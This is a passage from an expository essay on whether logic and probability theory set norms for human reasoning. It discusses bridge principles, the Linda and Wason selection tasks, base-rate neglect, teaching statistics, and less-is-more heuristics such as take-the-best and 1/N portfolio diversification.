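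No minimum above zero would be correct in general. The author might somehow know that exactly one of her 100 claims was false, and that it was equally likely to be any of them. Her credence in each claim would then be 0.99, and her credence in all of them together would be 0. If the claims could only be true together or false together, her credence in all of them would be 0.99. The figure of 0.37 assumes that the claims are independent, and the logic of the argument does not determine whether they are.

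To answer the objections about clutter and computation, Field applies the principle only to obvious implications, and only when the premises and conclusion are in question. He also argues that people do not need an exact credence in everything. Someone with a credence of ½ that a coin will land heads does not need an exact credence in "heads, or there will be a war next year", as long as her credence in it is not below ½.

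The principle depends on what counts as "obvious". Field counts an implication as obvious when the person ought to see it, and he accepts that this varies with who is judging whom. So we can't apply the principle without first deciding what the person should have noticed, and Cherniak's account of minimal rationality left a similar question open. Field's alternative is to list some simple rules and make each single step obligatory once the question comes up. A long proof then creates at most a chain of potential obligations. Many hard proofs don't create even that, because the hard part is thinking of the right step. Bertrand Russell's refutation of naive set theory takes only a few lines, but for a long time nobody saw it.

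Harman doubted that people can reason with probabilities at all, except in special cases, because the memory and computation required can grow explosively. This is a good objection to requiring a full set of coherent credences, but Field's principle demands much less, since a person needs credences only in the premises and conclusion before her and then has to add. It is still doubtful that she has precise numbers to add. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises another objection, that probability theory now makes logic redundant. That seems exaggerated, because the axioms of probability depend on which claims are logically true or incompatible. Field also notes that his principle can be combined with non-classical logics.

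### Guidance, evaluation and blame

The case of Belinda, who could not assess the evidence against her son, showed that a norm can be a standard of evaluation without being a command. Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, applies a similar distinction to logic and adds a third role. A *directive* guides a person who is deciding what to believe. An *evaluation* classifies a set of beliefs as good or defective, whether or not the person could have known this. An *appraisal* gives grounds for praising or blaming that person.

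In ethics, the standard for judging an act can differ from the standards for blaming the person who did it and for advising them beforehand. Steinberger imagines lending a bicycle to a friend whose car has broken down. The friend then dies in an accident on the way to work. For a utilitarian who judges acts by their actual consequences, lending the bicycle was wrong. But the lender could not have foreseen the accident and is not to blame, and the advice to "do whatever turns out best" would not have helped the lender decide.

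Steinberger's main point is that an objection to a bridge principle in one role may be irrelevant to the same principle in another.

| Objection to a bridge principle | Directive | Evaluation | Appraisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It forbids dropping a premise | applies | applies | applies |
| It fills the mind with trivial beliefs | applies | does not apply | applies, unless we judge by a very demanding standard |
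| Nobody can see all the implications | applies | does not apply | applies, unless we judge by a very demanding standard |
| It excuses people who know little logic | does not apply | applies | applies only if we judge by a very demanding standard |
| It condemns the author of the preface | applies | does not apply | depends on the context and the standard |
| It is too lenient about obvious implications | applies in ordinary cases with few beliefs | applies | depends on the context and the standard |

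The standard for appraisals varies because we expect more of some people than of others. A logic teacher can fault a beginner for missing a proof that uses only what the class has covered, but not for failing an exercise that depends on later material.

The preface paradox does not affect evaluations because Steinberger's standard for each belief is truth or knowledge. If one of the author's 100 claims is false, that belief was already defective, however good her evidence. By this standard, getting each belief right does not conflict with keeping the whole set consistent.

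According to Steinberger, much of the dispute with Harman comes from mixing up these roles. Harman asked whether logic can guide a reasoner. MacFarlane wavered between appraisal and evaluation, and Field, at least in his later work, was concerned with evaluation. Harman's claim that no bridge principle gives the guidance we expect is therefore compatible with Field's claim that logic sets a standard.

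Steinberger doubts that Field's principle could guide people, because they do not know their exact credences, and he suggests a version based on reasons. If, in a person's best estimation, some premises imply a conclusion, she has reasons to bring her beliefs into line. These reasons are practically decisive for a handful of beliefs, but modesty outweighs them for a whole book of beliefs. He admits that there is no sharp boundary between the two situations. This fits Field's principle, under which the lowest permissible credence in the conclusion falls gradually as premises are added. With a credence of 0.99 in every premise, it is 0.97 for three premises, 0.90 for ten and 0.50 for fifty. This sum supports Steinberger's advice, though a person can follow the advice without doing the sum.

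### Recent replies

Some philosophers have answered Harman by changing what logic is supposed to regulate. Massolo (2023), in *The normative role of logic for reasoning*, defends bridge principles for dialogue. This helps with clutter, since someone in a discussion has to answer only for the conclusions that others bring up. It is less clear how much it helps someone thinking alone. McHugh (2025), in *Logic and norms of reasoning*, separates norms for reasoning from norms for belief, and holds that logic directly supplies the norms for reasoning. If the two are separate, a valid inference can be faultless as reasoning even when its conclusion is too silly or pointless to believe. This would answer two of Harman's objections, although a person who has reasoned her way to a silly conclusion still needs other norms to decide what to do next.

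Niko Kolodny raised a different challenge in 2007, arguing that we have no reason to be consistent for its own sake. Someone who believes both p and not-p must have at least one belief that her evidence does not support, so she already violates the norm of following the evidence. She could also restore consistency by dropping the better supported belief, which would be no improvement. Kolodny's view fits the preface paradox well, because the author follows her evidence throughout and seems to do nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that logic might still matter indirectly, by shaping the evidence, since evidence that makes a claim probable makes everything the claim implies at least as probable.

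In a 2026 paper, van Remmen argues that arguments against the independent authority of logic succeed only for evaluation. When someone is trying to answer a question, facts about what implies what can guide her deductions, and van Remmen thinks the case for independent norms of logic is strong there. Steinberger had asked whether logic has each role at all, and raised the possibility that Harman is right about guidance and Field about evaluation. Van Remmen asks instead whether logic adds anything to the more general norms of belief and inquiry. Van Remmen's view is therefore not simply the reverse of that possibility, although it looks like it, because logic could be a good standard for evaluating beliefs and still add nothing to the demand that they fit the evidence.

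## Whether people can apply the formal rules, and whether teaching helps

A norm can guide a person's reasoning only if she can tell when it applies and then apply it correctly. On large problems she often cannot, because they require more computation than she can do. Psychologists have found that many people also make mistakes on problems that can be stated in a few sentences, and they have argued for decades about why. Some of these mistakes are much easier to correct than others.

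### The Linda problem

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports the best-known case. Students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. They then judged whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second claim cannot be more probable than the first. Yet 85% of 142 undergraduates chose the second.

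Tversky and Kahneman call this error the *conjunction fallacy*. They explain it by the *representativeness* heuristic, in which people judge how probable something is by how well it fits a type. Linda seems more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The wrong answer can still feel right to someone who knows the correct one. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould, quoted in Pothos and Pleskac's *Rethinking Rationality* (2022), knew the rule but still felt "a little homunculus in my head" protesting that Linda can't be just a bank teller.

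Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller but not a feminist". To discourage that reading, Tversky and Kahneman had another group rate each claim separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. When the bank teller claim was reworded as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still favored the conjunction. When students chose which claim to bet on for $10, 56% picked the conjunction. Statistics courses helped only in some versions of the problem. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several such courses, 36% made the error on the rating scale. But when the two claims were listed with six others, doctoral students in decision science did about as badly as beginners.

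Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argue in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that many participants were answering a different question. Listeners normally assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant. Linda's description is irrelevant if "probable" has its mathematical meaning, because the answer would be the same for anyone. A sensible listener may therefore take the word to mean "plausible" or "credible", in which case the popular answer is not a mistake. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students to explain the word to an imaginary foreigner, only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase. This is some evidence for their argument, but the most common paraphrase was "possibility", which could be a rough attempt at either meaning.

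Asking for counts made a much bigger difference. Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were both bank tellers and feminists. None of 20 students broke the rule in one study, and 3 of 23 did in another. When they instead asked about the probability that a woman drawn at random from the 200 belonged to each group, 16 of 24 broke it. Part of the improvement arose because people break the rule less often when they estimate numbers than when they rank claims. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute about 30 points of the 70-point difference between the usual versions to this.

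Tversky and Kahneman had already noticed the effect of using counts instead of percentages. When a question about a health survey asked students for percentages, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. Only 25% made this error when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group. They thought that counts help people see that one group is part of the other, but that people who judge only one group still rely on resemblance.

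Kahneman and Hertwig tested this together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to only one of the categories in the table. Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues", so the researchers also tried "bank tellers and are feminists". In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with 1,032 people.

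| Average estimate out of 100 | Bank tellers | "and feminists" | "and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, with one unrelated category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2001, with no other category | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, with five unrelated categories | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021, with no other category | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig's wording removed the effect only in the second version, but the larger replication of that version found an effect of about half a standard deviation with either wording. It found no effect for a second character, James, so the result depends on the description. Nobody in these groups contradicted themselves, because each person estimated only one category. Most people seem to check their answers against the conjunction rule when they compare two counts, but the rule has little influence on a single estimate.

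Ambiguous words cannot explain the errors people make when the chances are explicit. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, describe a game in which a single player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag with two blue chips and eight red ones. Both members of a rival team must draw blue, one from an identical bag and the other from a bag with eight blue chips out of ten. The single player wins with probability 0.2 and the team with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, but in a 2005 study 29% of adults favoured the team. Marshall and Meins found that adults who made more errors in such games also made more errors about people like Linda. Thinking aloud reduced errors about people but not about chips. So people do have difficulty with conjunctions, but much less than the 85% figure suggests.

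Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found that participants violated the conjunction rule less often when they could earn a small reward for the right answer, and less often still when they could discuss the problem with others.

### Wason's selection task

The psychologist Peter Wason designed a similar puzzle for logic in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 2 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) summarises early experiments in which 46% of people chose A and 2, 33% chose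 A alone and 4% chose correctly.

Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined 228 experiments. Of the responses that matched one of the four standard selections, 19% were correct with abstract rules and 29% with everyday rules, such as one about destinations and means of transport. These shares leave out people who made any other selection, so they overstate success. With rules about what people may or must do, such as "if a person is drinking beer, the person must be over 19", the share was 64%. This is weaker evidence of logical skill than it seems, because participants in this version take the rule for granted and look for people who break it, instead of testing whether the rule is true.

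Oaksford and Chater defend the common choices in the abstract task. They treat the cards as a sample from a larger world and ask how much turning each one over is likely to reduce a person's uncertainty about the rule. To test the claim that eating tripe makes people sick, for example, it makes sense to ask a sick person whether she has eaten tripe. Sickness and tripe-eating are both fairly rare, so finding them together would be good evidence. Asking one of the many healthy people would probably reveal only that she hasn't eaten any.

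Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that the rule holds and that letters and numbers are unrelated. Suppose also that 10% of cards have a vowel and 10% of the cards without one have an even number. By their formulas, the expected reduction in uncertainty is then 0.76 for A, 0.16 for 2, 0.05 for 7 and 0 for K, where learning the result of a fair coin toss counts as 1. This order matches people's preferences. If both percentages are 50% instead, the expected reduction is 0.31 for 7 and only 0.02 for 2.

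The defence therefore depends on rarity, but even numbers are not rare. It also depends on treating the cards as a sample, whereas Wason originally asked only whether the rule held for the four cards on the table. Turning over the 2 doesn't help answer that question, because nothing on its other side could break the rule. People may be using a habit that suits everyday hypotheses but gives the wrong answer here.

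The meta-analysis does not show whether the habit is a good one. Ragni and colleagues showed that people do not select each card independently, which rules out several theories. They favour an old account in which people differ in how well they grasp the importance of counterexamples. According to a critical reply quoted in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), their model often fails to fit the data, and the data cannot determine its parameters.

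### Base rates and counts

A third puzzle requires conditionalization. Suppose that 1% of the women in a screening programme have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. How probable is it that a woman with a positive test has cancer? When the physician David Eddy reported a nearly identical problem in 1982, 95 out of 100 doctors had answered about 75%. The formula gives

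P(cancer given positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

Psychologists call the usual mistake *base-rate neglect*, because people pay too little attention to how rare the disease is.

The same calculation is easier with 1,000 imaginary women. Ten have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the other 990, about 95 test positive. So 8 of the about 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again about 7.8%.

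Counts like these, which come from dividing one group into smaller ones, are *natural frequencies*. They help because the 8 and the 95 already reflect how many women have cancer and how many do not, so the reasoner only has to add and divide. The 80% and the 9.6% are shares of groups of very different sizes, so the reasoner has to multiply each by its group's size before comparing them. Rewriting them as "80 out of 100" and "96 out of 1,000" doesn't remove that step.

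In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students 15 problems of this sort. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases with percentages and in 46% with natural frequencies. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found the same pattern but lower averages, about 4% with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. Natural frequencies make a large difference, but most people who are given them still get the problem wrong without help.

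Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, went further and argued that most such errors do not violate probability theory. One of his reasons is that some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events, not to a single patient. But the answer of 75% is also wrong as an estimate of the share of positive tests that are correct. A better defense of the answer is that a doctor's patient is rarely a random member of the population and may have come because of a lump. Even so, to reach 75% after the test, the doctor would need to start with a credence of about 26% that the patient has cancer, and the problem gives 1%.

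Psychologists also disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage proposed that human minds evolved to handle them. Others think any format works if it shows how the groups fit inside one another. In 2001, Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez found evidence for the second view. People did about as well with numbers of chances for a single case, such as "8 chances out of 1,000", as they did with counts. Both sides recommend laying out the groups, so the disagreement matters little for teaching.

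### How much the errors prove

In the interview with Polonioli, Sturm complained that philosophers keep citing the Linda and Wason tasks as evidence that people are bad reasoners. A student who uses Linda's description is attending to the evidence she was given, yet researchers in the same programme fault people in other experiments for ignoring evidence. Sturm did not deny that people make errors, but he thought that "representativeness" only named a process nobody understands, and that a list of such names was not a theory of human judgment.

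Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule out the kind of charitable reading that Sturm suggests. In one experiment, they avoided the word "probability". Participants imagined 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, and would win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared. Most preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one. This result is not conclusive, because people might have been betting on the number of greens and reds in any order, as a critic pointed out in 1986. That would give the popular choice a probability of 0.082 and the other 0.041.

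Their evidence from doctors is harder to explain away. Asked about a patient with a blood clot in the lung, doctors tended to rank "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" as more probable than "partial paralysis". Across five such problems, an average of 91% violated the rule, and 60 of the 62 doctors who answered a follow-up question had understood that the patient could also have other symptoms. When the researchers showed a further 24 doctors their own errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers, as they presumably would have if they had meant something else by "probable".

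Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had built their problems to produce errors, so the results do not measure how often people reason badly. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's own programme but not with his attempt to discredit the earlier findings. That seems fair, because the errors are real even if a change of wording can prevent many of them. The findings do not show whether these errors do any harm outside the laboratory.

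### Teaching logic

Cheng, Holyoak, Nisbett and colleagues (1986), in *Pragmatic versus Syntactic Approaches to Training Deductive Reasoning*, tested students on the selection task before and after a university logic course with about 40 hours of teaching. Performance improved by about 3%, which could easily have been chance. If people fail the task because they don't know the logic of "if", the course should have helped more. In a laboratory experiment, a short lesson on the conditional helped only when it came with worked examples of selection problems.

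This result fits Harman's distinction between implication and inference. The students had learned what follows from what, but in the selection task they had to decide which evidence to look for, and rules of implication alone don't determine that. Someone can know that "if p then q" is false when p is true and q is false, and still not think of turning over the 7.

Teaching a more specific rule worked better. Cheng and colleagues briefly taught students how to check whether someone had violated an obligation, and the students then made better choices on problems they could interpret that way. In 1988 Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett found that graduate training in law, medicine and psychology improved reasoning with conditionals, while training in chemistry did not. Perhaps students in the first three subjects get more practice with permissions, obligations and uncertain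 causes. The students chose their own subjects, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would be.

### Teaching statistics and forecasting

Statistical rules transfer better. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking About Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers (roughly, that larger samples are a more reliable guide to the whole). After a short session with the rule and some examples, participants gave statistical answers to 64% of everyday problems, compared with 42% for people without training. Teaching only the rule or only the examples had about half this effect.

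The same researchers tested whether a statistics course affected thinking outside the classroom. They telephoned some students near the start of the course and others near the end, for what they said was a sports survey. One question was why baseball's best newcomer usually does worse in his second year. A statistical answer is that an outstanding first season is partly luck, which is unlikely to recur. Such answers came from 16% of the students called near the start and 37% of those called near the end. Nothing in the call reminded students of the course, and most still overlooked chance. In a later experiment, Fong and Nisbett found that two weeks after training, people used the law of large numbers less in subjects they had not practised than in those they had, but still more than untrained people did.

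In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer compared two computer tutorials on base-rate problems. One taught people to put probabilities into Bayes' formula, and the other taught them to translate the probabilities into natural frequencies. Both groups applied what they had learned to new problems equally well. But the people who learned to use natural frequencies improved more at first and retained the skill better over the following weeks and months, while those who learned the formula forgot much of it.

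More recent work supports teaching with counts and diagrams. In 2025 Nicole Steib and colleagues compared four short courses for 515 law and medical students. All four improved performance, and the one that taught the "double tree" worked best. This diagram splits a group of people first by disease and then by test result, and again in the opposite order. The double-tree course worked about equally well for students who were good and bad at mathematics, whereas in the other courses the stronger students tended to learn more.

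The earlier studies used problems with known answers, whereas Chang, Chen, Mellers and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, studied forecasts of real political events in tournaments that US intelligence sponsored over four years. They randomly assigned some forecasters to a training module of less than an hour that taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and revise them as news arrived. They measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, on which lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

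The trained forecasters' scores were 6% to 11% better than those of the control group in each of the four years. That would lower an average score of 0.20 to between about 0.18 and 0.19. The improvement is modest, but the training was short and the questions varied widely. Because the module combined several lessons, the experiment does not show which of them worked, or how much of the improvement came from probability theory rather than general advice about looking for information.

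The results weaken the argument that formal norms are useless to people because people cannot follow them. Someone who works out 8 out of 103 is conditionalizing, even if she has never seen the formula. A general course in logic is harder to defend as a way to get better at testing claims. The A and the 7 are still the right cards to turn over, but people are more likely to choose them after practicing looking for violations than after a semester of proofs.

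## When simple rules predict better than complex ones

Someone who does a complicated calculation correctly can still predict worse than someone who uses a simple heuristic. Psychologists call it a *less-is-more effect* when using less information or computation gives more accurate judgments. This differs from the mistakes people make about Linda, Wason's cards and medical tests, which are failures to apply a formal rule correctly. Heuristics also save effort, but a less-is-more effect would be a reason to use them even if thinking took no effort. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) claim that more information or computation makes predictions worse beyond some point, though they add that using the least information isn't always best.

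### Three heuristics

*Take-the-best*, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed in 1996, is a heuristic for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It uses yes-or-no clues, called *cues*. The *validity* of a cue is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs it distinguishes. Suppose that in 20 pairs of familiar cities only one city has a university, and that this city is the larger one in 14 of them. The validity of the university cue is then 14/20, or 0.7. Someone who uses take-the-best proceeds as follows:

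1. Check the cue with the highest validity.
2. If only one of the two cities has the feature, stop and choose that city.
3. If both or neither have it, go on to the cue with the next highest validity. If no cue distinguishes the cities, guess.

*Tallying* uses all the cues but treats them as equally important. The person counts the features each city has and chooses the city with more. The *1/N rule* is a similar heuristic that divides money, time or anything else equally among N options.

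Take-the-best and tallying can disagree, as they do about these two imaginary cities:

| Cue | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| Top football team | 0.85 | yes | no |
| University | 0.70 | no | yes |
| Trade fair | 0.65 | no | yes |

Both cities have an airport, so someone using take-the-best moves on to the football team, stops there and chooses City A. Someone using tallying counts two features for City A and three for City B, and chooses City B.

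Which answer is better depends on how much each cue contributes. Suppose the most accurate judgments come from adding up the cues with weights of 4 for the football team, 2 for the university and 1 for the trade fair. City A is then the better answer, because the university and trade fair together can't outweigh the team. If the three weights are equal, City B is better. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) call information *noncompensatory* when later cues, even combined, can never outweigh an earlier one. When information is noncompensatory and take-the-best checks the cues from largest weight to smallest, no weighted sum can do better.

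### Why ignoring information can help

Weights like 4, 2 and 1 are rarely known in advance, and a reasoner who estimates them from a few examples may get them badly wrong. Statisticians describe the problem by imagining that someone applies the same method to many samples from the same source. The *bias* of the method is the difference between its average prediction and the truth. Its *variance* is a measure of how much its predictions change from one sample to another. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

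expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Noise is the unpredictable variation in whatever one is trying to predict, and no method can remove it.

Suppose two forecasters want to estimate the true average of a quantity whose individual observations have a standard deviation of 5. One ignores the data and always gives the same guess, which is off by 1. Her bias is 1 and her variance is 0, so her expected squared error is 1. The other uses the mean of n independent observations, which has no bias and a variance of 5²/n = 25/n. The fixed guess is better whenever n is below 25. His expected squared error is 2.5 with 10 observations, 1 with 25, and 0.25 with 100. If they have to predict the next observation instead, its noise adds 25 to both errors and the ranking stays the same.

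The fixed guess does well only because it is close to the truth. If it were off by 3, its squared error would be 9, and it would beat the mean of one or two observations but not the mean of three.

Complex models usually have low bias and high variance, because a model flexible enough to fit any pattern also fits accidents in the sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to random samples of 30 days from London's temperature record for 2000. The more bends they allowed in a curve, the better it matched the 30 days, but a fairly simple polynomial, of degree 4, predicted new observations best. They then invented a place where the true pattern was a polynomial of degree 3. Curves of degree 2 predicted better than curves of degree 10, even though only the degree-10 curves could match the true pattern.

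The same reasoning applies to take-the-best. Nearly all competing methods are flexible enough to reproduce any set of answers it gives, so any advantage it has over them must come from lower variance rather than lower bias. Take-the-best ranks each cue by its own validity and ignores any overlap between cues, such as whether cities with an airport also tend to have a trade fair. A method that estimates these overlaps needs much more data to do so accurately.

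### Prediction contests

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared the heuristics with *multiple regression*, a standard statistical method that finds the weights that best fit the known cases. They used 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, ten of them from a textbook on regression. In one task, each method had to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The researchers fitted each method to part of the data and tested it on the rest. Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages:

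| Method | Cues used | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| One cue, checked in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the known cases best but lost nine percentage points on new ones. Take-the-best's lead of three points is modest, but when Gigerenzer's group asked audiences to guess the result in advance, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression. Relying on one cue worked much less well when the cues came in random order (last row of the table), so the success of take-the-best depends on knowing which cues are good.

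Some rival methods are more powerful than regression. Todd and Gigerenzer report that the heuristics did "nearly as well" as far more sophisticated Bayesian methods, so the Bayesian methods did slightly better. In 2003 Nick Chater, Mike Oaksford and colleagues tested take-the-best on city populations against a neural network, a decision-tree program and two methods that judge a new case by its similarity to old ones. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when the methods had learned from up to 40% of the cities, but the complex methods did better when they had learned from more.

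Henry Brighton found a flaw in this test in 2006. Chater and his colleagues had scored the methods on all the cities, including those the methods had learned from, which favours a method that memorises its examples. When Brighton scored them only on new cities, take-the-best did better at every sample size. He found similar results in most of the 20 earlier data sets.

Take-the-best can also lose where it seems most suited to the task. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with noncompensatory, uncorrelated cues, in which take-the-best has no bias. They compared it with a more laborious version that accounts for the overlap between cues when ranking them. The laborious version predicted better because it had lower variance. In another artificial environment, take-the-best predicted better. Even researchers who design an environment therefore have difficulty telling from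 its description which method will do better.

*How (far) can rationality be naturalized?* (Gigerenzer and Sturm, 2012) describes a 2008 study by Wübben and Wangenheim of how managers in the airline and clothing industries predict which customers will buy again. The managers treated a customer as inactive if he or she had bought nothing for nine months. The study compared this rule with the Pareto/NBD model, a statistical model in which each customer buys at random times at his or her own average rate and may drop out at any time. The managers' rule classified more customers correctly in both industries.

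A later study had the opposite result. *A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts* compares the model with heuristics at identifying customers who will buy again, predicting how much and when each will buy, and picking out the best customers. It reports that forecasts based on the model did better. The nine-month rule also contains more information than it seems to. It would be useless for a bakery, and the managers presumably arrived at nine months by watching their own customers for years.

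### Dividing money equally

The best-known less-is-more effect comes from finance. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how an investor who cares only about the average and variance of returns should divide money among investments. The method, *mean-variance optimisation*, helped win him a Nobel Prize in 1990. According to Gigerenzer and Sturm, he used the 1/N rule for his own retirement savings.

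DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 optimising models on seven data sets. The models included Markowitz's method and several later ones designed to cope with errors in the estimates. Each model's portfolio for a given month was based on the previous ten years of monthly returns. No model was consistently better than 1/N on any of three measures. The first was the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. The second was the *certainty-equivalent return*, which is the guaranteed return that an investor would find just as good as the risky portfolio. The third was *turnover*, which is the amount of trading a strategy requires.

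An example in an earlier draft of the paper, *1/N* (2006), illustrates how optimisation magnifies small errors. Two investments each have a true average return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and they move almost in step, with a correlation of 0.99. Since they are equally good, the investor should put half the money in each. Now suppose the investor overestimates the first return as 9%. The optimal shares are proportional to

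9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

Dividing each by their sum, 0.17, gives 635% for the first investment and −535% for the second. With these weights, the investor should borrow and sell an amount of the second investment worth more than five times her wealth, and use the proceeds to buy more of the first. This is an enormous gamble, and without the error of one percentage point she would have split her money evenly.

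DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, with returns like those of the US stock market, Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months of data to do better than 1/N for 25 investments, and about 6,000 months, or 500 years, for 50. Investors normally use five or ten years of data.

Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derive similar figures from theory. Let S be the best possible monthly Sharpe ratio and d the fraction of it that 1/N achieves. In large samples, Markowitz's method has the higher Sharpe ratio only if the number of months is greater than about

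N × (1 + d²/S²) / (1 − d²)

With S at 0.144, which is close to the figure for large US companies, and d at 0.85, an investor with 50 investments needs about 6,400 months of data, or over 500 years. If 1/N achieved only half of the best Sharpe ratio, the same formula would give about 870 months, or 72 years. The 500-year figure therefore depends on 1/N already being nearly as good as the best portfolio. Yuan and Zhou prove that 1/N approaches the best possible Sharpe ratio as the number of investments grows, if a single factor, such as the movement of the whole market, drives all the returns and the other risks cancel out.

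Optimisation does better with few investments and long records. Yuan and Zhou grouped US companies by size into 5 to 100 portfolios, used 30 years of data for each estimate, and measured annual Sharpe ratios from 2003 to 2022. They also tried mixing 1/N with the *minimum-variance portfolio*, which an investor chooses by estimating risks but not average returns.

| Number of portfolios | 1/N | Markowitz's method | 1/N mixed with minimum-variance |
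|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

Information beyond past returns helped even with thousands of companies. From 1997 to 2020, 1/N had a Sharpe ratio of 0.52, and combining it with a portfolio that a neural network chose using facts about the companies raised the ratio to 1.26. Yuan and Zhou warn that such gains may not last, because profits from such portfolios have tended to shrink over time.

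Some finance researchers think the original comparison was unfair to optimisation. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame the short moving window, which often produces implausible expectations about future returns. When they used longer records, or even simple, plausible assumptions, optimised portfolios usually beat 1/N. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, found that investors with modest forecasting ability gain substantially from Markowitz's approach.

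Other researchers still find 1/N hard to beat. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison by DeMiguel and colleagues and reached the conclusion in their title, *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*. Bowei Li warns that tests on a small number of data sets can suffer from selection bias, and so compares 1/N with 13 supposedly better rules on many data sets. Gelmini and Uberti's conclusion is compatible with the defences of optimisation, because an investor who knows only the last ten years of returns should be wary of optimising, while one with better information can profit from it. DeMiguel and colleagues proposed 1/N as a benchmark that more sophisticated methods should have to beat, not as an investment strategy.

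### Small and large worlds

More data would eventually solve the investor's problem, if the market stayed the same for long enough. Gigerenzer and Sturm argue that in many other decisions, people lack the inputs that optimisation needs altogether. They rely on Savage's distinction between small worlds, such as lotteries, and the large worlds in which people mostly live. Someone choosing a career does not know all the careers open to her, what each would lead to, or how much she would value the results. She therefore has no complete list of outcomes to which she could assign probabilities and utilities.

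She could replace the real problem with a simpler one and optimise that, but the best solution to the simpler problem may be a bad one for the real one. Gigerenzer and Sturm compare this with making chess manageable by shrinking the board to four squares by four and removing some pieces.

This argument is separate from the evidence about 1/N. In the portfolio contest, the investor knows which investments are available and lacks only good estimates of how they will perform. Gigerenzer and Sturm themselves treat this contest as the mildest kind of uncertainty, in which new cases come from the same population as the old. Uncertainty is greater when the population changes, for example when doctors in Michigan use a test for heart attacks that researchers developed on patients in Boston. It is greatest when something happens that nobody had considered, as when a warming climate brings new predators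 to northern animals. The contests described here mostly concern the mildest kind, so they are only indirect evidence about surprises. Heuristics also need inputs, since a person cannot divide money equally among N options without a list of them.

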